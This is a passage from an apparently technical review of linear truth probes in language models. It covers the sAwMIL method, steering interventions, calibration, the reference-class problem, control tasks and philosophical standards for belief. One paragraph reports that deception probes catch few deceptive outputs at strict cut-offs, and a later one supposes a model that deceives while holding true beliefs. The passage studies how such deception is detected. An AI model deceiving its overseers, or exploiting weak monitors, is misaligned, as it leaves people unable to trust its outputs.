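2. The method relabels the tokens. A token counts as positive only if it scores near the top and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
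3. A second support-vector machine learns from the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train further detectors for false statements and for "neither", and combine the three scores into probabilities. They also use conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set cut-offs. The probe then returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with two labels means the probe is uncertain.

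The sAwMIL paper uses five criteria to judge probes. *Correlation* is performance on new statements from the training dataset, and *generalization* is performance on other datasets. *Manipulation* requires the direction to affect the model's output, and *locality* requires the effect to fall mainly on relevant words. The main results don't use the fifth criterion, *selectivity*. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, sAwMIL generalized best. The two-way probes, including a mass-mean probe and Bürger and colleagues' classifier, often confidently labeled statements about invented places as true or false.

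That comparison is somewhat unfair to the two-way probes. They had no training examples of the third class, so they could indicate "neither" only through uncertainty, while sAwMIL was trained to recognise it. A three-way support-vector machine trained on similar examples, using only the last token, did about as well as sAwMIL on that token but worse when it had to score every token. Every "neither" statement also contains invented names, so a detector for that class may be responding to unfamiliar names. Real places that a model has not learned about would be a better test.

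Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites in the model. Exactly opposite directions have a cosine of −1, and the cosine between their true and false directions was higher, especially for sAwMIL. The conclusion doesn't follow, because each detector also has to exclude the "neither" statements, which can change its direction. Suppose that true statements have activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" ones (0, 1). True and false are exact opposites here, but the widest gap between the true statements and the other two groups lies along (1, −1), and the widest gap between the false statements and the other two lies along (−1, −1). Those directions have a cosine of 0 because each has a second component, which serves only to exclude the "neither" statements.

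### What interventions add

Even a probe that distinguished truth from everything that correlates with it might detect information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for an activation pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry *information* about the property, the model must *use* that information, and the pattern must be able to *misrepresent* the property.

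A probe's accuracy measures only how well it separates true statements from false ones. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that linear separation at one layer doesn't guarantee that the model uses the difference, since a later layer can map both groups to the same output. They also trained image classifiers on coloured pictures of clothing, and a probe could recover the colour from the activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task.

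Interventions test use by changing the activations and watching the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stopped the model after "The city of Riga is in" and moved the activation forwards or backwards along a probe's direction. They recorded the change $\Delta$ in the log probability of the correct continuation, $c$, and of a random one of the same length, $r$. The effect specific to the correct answer is

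$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^{+} - \Delta_c^{-}) - (\Delta_r^{+} - \Delta_r^{-})$$

Suppose the two moves change the correct answer by +0.6 and −0.4, and the same moves along a random direction change it by +0.2 and −0.1. Then $\beta_3$ is (0.6 + 0.4) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.7. The reported result is the absolute value of $\beta_3$ divided by the variation that the four averages leave unexplained. At the strongest dose, pooled over 48 combinations of model and dataset, it was 0.439 for sAwMIL's true direction, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' classifier and 0.155 for the mass-mean probe.

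Taking the absolute value hides the sign of the effect, so a direction that made correct answers less likely would score just as well. Ying and colleagues found that steering along their general truth direction did slightly lower the odds of correct answers. A random continuation is also a weak control, because a direction that made any plausible country more likely would raise "Latvia" above random text. Detecting this problem requires a comparison with a wrong country, such as "Estonia".

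Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, reversed the usual order by starting with the change in output they wanted. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They then searched for directions that produce "Yes" when added to a model's activations on false statements and "No" when removed from its activations on true ones, while leaving responses to ordinary instructions nearly unchanged. To test several directions at once, they took random mixtures with no negative weights, which together form a "cone". The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the intervention switched.

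| Directions in the cone | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| two | 100 | 100 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 |
| three | 53.7 | 100 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 |
| four | 43.1 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 |
| five | 27.1 | 97.3 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 |

The larger models therefore have at least five perpendicular directions that switch the answer. Yu and colleagues also report that only the first overlaps with the ordinary mass-mean direction, with a cosine between 0.12 and 0.23 in the Gemma 9B model. The others have cosines of around one in a hundred million or less. Even random directions usually overlap far more than that, so values this close to zero must come from the search procedure and aren't evidence about the model.

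It is also unclear whether these directions represent truth. The search selects any direction that makes the model say "Yes" instead of "No", so a direction for agreement would do equally well. When the models could answer with any word, they sometimes said "Sí" or "Nein". This shows that the effect isn't limited to two English words, but it is consistent with agreement as well as truth. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish the two. Adding a truth direction to a false statement should change the answer from "Yes" to "No", while adding an agreement direction should leave it at "Yes".

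An intervention can thus establish that a direction matters to the output without identifying what it represents. Marks and Tegmark's direction from likely and unlikely text also moved false statements towards "true". Walker and colleagues trained mass-mean probes on the same likely and unlikely text and tested them on the true and false statements. They compared ordinary activations with *centroids*, which measure how strongly a part of the network responds to a small change in each number it receives. For a component $f$ with input $h$, entry $i$ of the centroid is

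$$\mu_i = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_i}$$

At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes on centroids transferred better to the true and false statements, even though the probes' training text contained no factual claims and so gave them no examples of truth to learn from. Walker and colleagues take the better transfer as confirmation that centroids capture the action of producing a truthful statement. An explanation at least as natural is that plausibility and truth are more closely linked in the centroids, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

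Harding's third condition, misrepresentation, can be tested only on statements that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers that humans use only ten percent of their brains. If the probe scores that statement as true, and moving the activation towards "false" corrects the answer, then the direction encodes the model's mistake and the model uses it to answer. A probe that scored the statement as false would match the facts better, but it would not track what the model uses to answer.

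## What do accuracy and transfer scores establish?

An accuracy of 94% describes a probe's results across a set of statements. Someone using the probe usually wants to know how far to trust its classification of one statement. That reliability can differ widely from the overall accuracy, as some invented examples show.

### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a test set contains 900 affirmative statements and 100 negated ones. A probe that labels 99% of the affirmative statements correctly and is at chance on the negated ones would get about 891 + 50 = 941 right. Its overall accuracy would be 94.1%, even though its label for a negated statement such as "Lyon is not in Peru" is no more reliable than a coin toss. The score also depends on the mix of statements, and would fall to 74.5% if the test set had equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

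The share of false statements matters too. Suppose another probe flags 95% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On a test set that is half false, 95% of its flags are right. Now suppose somebody runs it on 10,000 statements, of which only 2% are false. It flags 190 of the 200 false statements and 490 of the 9,800 true ones, so only 190 of its 680 flags are right, or about 28%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the statements is false, the chance that a flagged statement really is false is

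$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The probe's accuracy is 95% on both sets, and its AUROC can also be the same on both, so the problem doesn't show up in either score. Here, 99.9% of the statements the probe leaves unflagged are true, but 98% of all the statements were true before any were flagged.

A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms, but it may also miss nearly all the cases the probe is meant to catch. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on material unlike their training data and found AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.72. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of honest cases, the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of deceptive ones. If 2% of cases were deceptive, only about 13% of the cases flagged by even the best probe would be deceptive. These probes are meant to detect deception by the model rather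 than false input statements, but the same calculation applies to truth probes.

A cut-off can also fail on a new kind of claim. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities labels anything with a score above 0 as true. On ten statements of a new kind, the two true ones score 9 and 10, and the eight false ones score between 1 and 8. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the probe labels all ten statements true, so its accuracy is 20%. Accuracy can fall this low only because most of the statements are false. When every true statement scores above every false one, a misplaced cut-off can misclassify only one of the two groups, so accuracy can't fall below 50% on a set with equal numbers of true and false statements.

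Cut-offs vary in practice. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. For one of the four models they probed, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

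They also checked whether one can take the probe's output as the probability that a statement is correct. They sorted the outputs into ten bins and measured the *expected calibration error*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average output}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ statements fall into bin $b$. The average error was 0.341. A probe would have an error of about that size if it gave an output of 0.90 to statements of which only 56% were correct. Rescaling the outputs with the help of labelled examples reduced the average to 0.135, but in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style the error stayed above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration.

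### The reference-class problem

It seems that we could avoid the trouble with mixtures by looking up the probe's accuracy on the right kind of statement. But a statement belongs to many kinds at once. Suppose the 1,000 statements in the first example also divide by subject:

| | Affirmative | Negated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 594 of 600 (99%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 624 of 650 (96%) |
| Animals | 297 of 300 (99%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 317 of 350 (91%) |
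| Total | 891 of 900 (99%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 941 of 1,000 (94.1%) |

The chance that the probe is right about "Lyon is not in Peru" is 94.1% if we count it simply as a statement, 96% as a statement about a city, 50% as a negated statement and 60% as a negated statement about a city. A single case has no frequency of its own, so the chance we give depends on which class we put the statement in. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem.

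The usual advice is to choose the narrowest class for which there are enough data. Here that is probably the negated city statements, but there are only 50 of them, so sampling error alone makes any accuracy from about 46% to 74% plausible. We could narrow the class further, to negated statements about French cities or to negated statements that mention Peru. Neither contains the other, so we can't use the advice to choose between them. The narrowest possible class contains only the statement itself. The probe's accuracy on it is either 0% or 100%, and we can't find out which without already knowing whether Lyon is in Peru.

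In Mishra and colleagues' results, the probes' AUROC, averaged over models and styles, was 0.71 for questions in rheumatology and 0.86 for questions about the kidneys. It was also at least as high for rare diseases as for common ones. For one model and the patient's style, it was 0.88 for rare diseases and 0.75 for common ones. A question about a rare rheumatic disease therefore belongs both to rheumatology, where the probes do relatively badly, and to rare diseases, where they do relatively well.

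Knowing what a probe detects would help to choose the class. For example, if it detects the association between a city and its country, then whether a statement contains "not" matters but the length of the city's name doesn't. But we can't infer what the probe detects from the score, because the same accuracies are compatible with several accounts of it.

### How much 1,500 statements can show

Marks and Tegmark's set of city claims joined by "and" contains 1,500 statements, all built from one template. If a probe labelled 99% of a random sample of that size correctly, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But that margin would apply only to further statements built from the same template.

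Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. Suppose $n$ statements come from several templates, with $m$ statements from each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the probe's successes on two statements from the same template. For estimating accuracy on statements in general, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

independently chosen statements. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 1,500 statements from 30 templates are worth about 254. If all 1,500 come from one template, they are worth about 10, and even a million would be worth no more than that. Even this is generous, because it assumes that somebody picked the template at random, whereas researchers choose templates that are easy to fill in and label.

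Probes tend to score higher on synthetic material. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), small non-linear probes reached 97.5% to 99.2% accuracy on a synthetic benchmark, while the lowest score on the natural-language benchmarks was 80%. Some of that gap may arise because the natural-language questions are harder for the models.

Natural questions can also have hidden regularities. Mishra and colleagues varied one thing at a time to find out what makes transfer fail. Their probes, trained on textbook prose, averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style. AUROC fell by an average of only 0.03 on medical specialties left out of training and about 0.10 on the other three styles. On two other collections of medical exam questions, it fell by 0.12 and 0.21. The larger drop was on MedMCQA, where the probes scored between 0.52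 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions made no difference.

Mishra and colleagues suggest, by elimination, that the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. If so, a "kind of claim" can depend on a detail as obscure as how someone wrote the false statements. Another possible cause is that the models learned less of the material MedMCQA covers. That could also explain why a probe trained on MedMCQA did badly on the original questions (AUROC 0.607), since a probe has little to learn from a model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

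### When training and test statements overlap

A test score also establishes less if the test statements resemble particular training statements. Suppose a researcher shuffles all the statements about cities and sets aside a fifth for testing. "Lyon is in Egypt" may end up in the test set while "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru" are in the training set. The probe would then be tested on a city it was trained on, even though no statement appears in both sets.

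*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. The probes predict whether a model's answer is wrong, so a probe could improve its score by recognising people about whom the model usually answers correctly. One non-linear probe for a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random, but only 0.765 when all the questions about a person were kept together in either the training or the test data. Another method's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. The test results were also pooled differently for the two splits, so having the same people in the training and test data may not explain the whole gap.

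Overlap between training and test data can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of examples with nearly identical wording but opposite labels. A random split often divided a pair between the training and test sets. At one layer, accuracy was then 24.4%, far below chance, because test examples resembled training examples with the opposite label. Keeping each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%. Truth datasets also contain such pairs when a true statement and a false one differ only in the country they name, so a score well below 50% doesn't always mean the probe has learned a feature associated with falsehood.

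Overlap between training and test data sometimes makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in written reasoning and found that keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. Researchers have to test splits with and without overlap to know whether it affects a probe's score.

When city statements are split by city, countries such as France still appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting by country as well would remove that overlap, but the two sets would still share a sentence template. Removing that too requires testing on sentences of another form, which is already a test of transfer.

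### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it is good at memorising. The classic check for this comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a random label and kept it the same at every occurrence, so "dog" might always be labelled "verb". A probe can only learn such labels word by word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

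| Probe | Real parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the non-linear one can learn almost any labelling of the words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

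Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the model had random weights. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task quite unlike a real linguistic one.

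A more basic difficulty is that control tasks may not suit truth probes, which classify whole sentences. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised the arbitrary label for "dog" can use it again in the test. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if we give each one an arbitrary label, even a probe with a perfect memory can only guess on new sentences.

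Researchers still use random labels in this way. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and trained new probes, whose AUROC averaged 0.488. This result rules out a mistake in the procedure that would give a high score whatever the labels were. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the original probes detect correctness and not some spurious structure in the activations, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to plausibility as thoroughly as their link to truth. If the original probes had detected only plausibility, the new probes would have scored just as poorly. For the same reason, high selectivity doesn't show that the activations genuinely encode the target property, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) claims that it does.

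A better control preserves one suspected shortcut and removes any other link between the states and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that separate successful from failed states in a model's step-by-step reasoning. The suspected shortcut is a state's position in the reasoning, since some positions succeed more often than others. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so the real probes had learned more than position.

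The same idea would work for statements about cities. If a researcher suspects that a probe has only learned which countries usually appear in true statements, they can shuffle the labels among statements that name the same country. A probe that relied on the countries alone would do equally well with the shuffled labels. But each such control tests for only one shortcut, which the researcher has to think of first.

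### Whose errors does accuracy count?

Even without these problems, a score would not separate the probe's errors from the model's, because the labels record what is true rather than what the model represents as true.

Suppose a model represents 90% of the statements in a set correctly, and a probe recovers the model's view of a statement 95% of the time, independently of whether that view is right. The probe's label is correct if both are right or if the two errors cancel out:

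$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

A probe accuracy of 86% could come from a model that is right 90% of the time and a probe that recovers its view 95% of the time, or from a model that is right 95% of the time and a probe that recovers its view 90% of the time. The score alone can't distinguish a slightly ignorant model from a slightly inaccurate probe. The wrong probe can even score higher. If the model is right 90% of the time, a probe that recovered its view perfectly would score 90%, but one that detected some other correlate of truth could easily score 93%.

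### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who had tested probes on negated statements, ask in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) what else a representation needs before it is useful to call it a belief. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. For each standard, the last column of the table gives a feature other than belief that could meet it on its own.

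| Standard | Test | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score the probe on settled facts that the model should know | being true and easy to verify online |
| Coherence | Compare its outputs for negations, combinations and rewordings | being true in some other possible world |
| Uniformity | Apply the same probe, unchanged, to other subjects | being what a reliable source would write |
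| Use | Alter the representation and see whether the model's performance changes as expected | being a statement the model is about to agree with |

The case for *accuracy* is that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. One starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data. This would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods, but they found it much harder to test.

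If a *coherent* probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" a probability of 0.8, it must give the two joined by "and" a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. It should also give the same probability to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". These tests need no labels, so they work even for claims whose truth nobody knows.

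Consistency requirements also provide a check on individual verdicts, which accuracy does not. Suppose a probe gives "Lyon is not in Peru" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon is in Peru" a probability of 0.7. The two statements can't both be true, so at least one of these probabilities must be badly wrong, however accurate the probe is on negated statements or on cities. Passing the check proves little, though, because a probe that detected what is true in a consistent work of fiction would always pass.

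Transfer scores measure *uniformity*, Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the same procedure work across subjects. If the truth direction reverses between two subjects, they count that as two procedures. Training a new probe for every dataset therefore doesn't test uniformity. They admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't use a probe to find out what it believes about a new subject. They would also accept a representation that moves between layers if researchers had a rule for predicting where to look.

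To test for *use*, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, the representation seems to play the role of a belief. Such tests are harder to design than tests for grammar. If we change a model's representation of a subject from plural to singular, we know it should switch from "are" to "is", but the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal is to deceive also needs true beliefs, but it will use them to say something different.

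Accuracy and transfer scores together address only two of the four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein say that current models may have no representation that meets all four, in which case they think it wouldn't be very useful to say that the models have beliefs.

### Do models represent the world at all?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that models have internal representations of the world. They use five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. Internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

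Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes still identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, so the model's activations carry information about the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model represents the Othello board. The activations might record only the list of moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from the moves. Interventions provide evidence against this explanation. When researchers edited the activations to reflect a change in one square's colour, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board.

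As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 saw examples linking names for shades of red to numerical colour codes and could then match names for shades of blue to their codes. For selection, they compare training to evolution, because training keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors. They conclude that models have robust representations, but leave open whether models also have beliefs and desires, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals.

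Othello-GPT is good evidence that a model can represent the state of a board, but it doesn't by itself establish a truth direction, because Othello-GPT doesn't classify sentences about the board as true or false. Similarly, a language model could represent Lyon as a French city, and use that to answer questions, without having any single feature common to all the statements it treats as true.

Sceptics can also point to later work, described by Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, suggesting that Othello-GPT has no single consistent method for tracking the board. It seems to combine many local rules, which sometimes conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this finding and reply that a representation may be present but extremely complex and dependent on context. If a language model represents truth through a similar mix of local rules, a linear probe trained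 on one kind of claim might find only the rules that apply to that kind.

The deeper objection is that a representation must be able to be wrong, which requires a standard of correctness. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog whose brain state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. We can call the response to a bee a mistake only if the state has the job of detecting flies. Evolution can assign that job. A language model's initial training rewards it for predicting text, so its internal states may have the job of tracking what people write rather than how things are. One answer, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Mollo and Millière, is that later training on human preferences rewards factual accuracy and so can give some of these states the job of representing the world.

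The dispute matters when a model's internal state marks a common misconception as true. That state is mistaken if its function is to track the facts, but it may be correct if its function is to track what people write.
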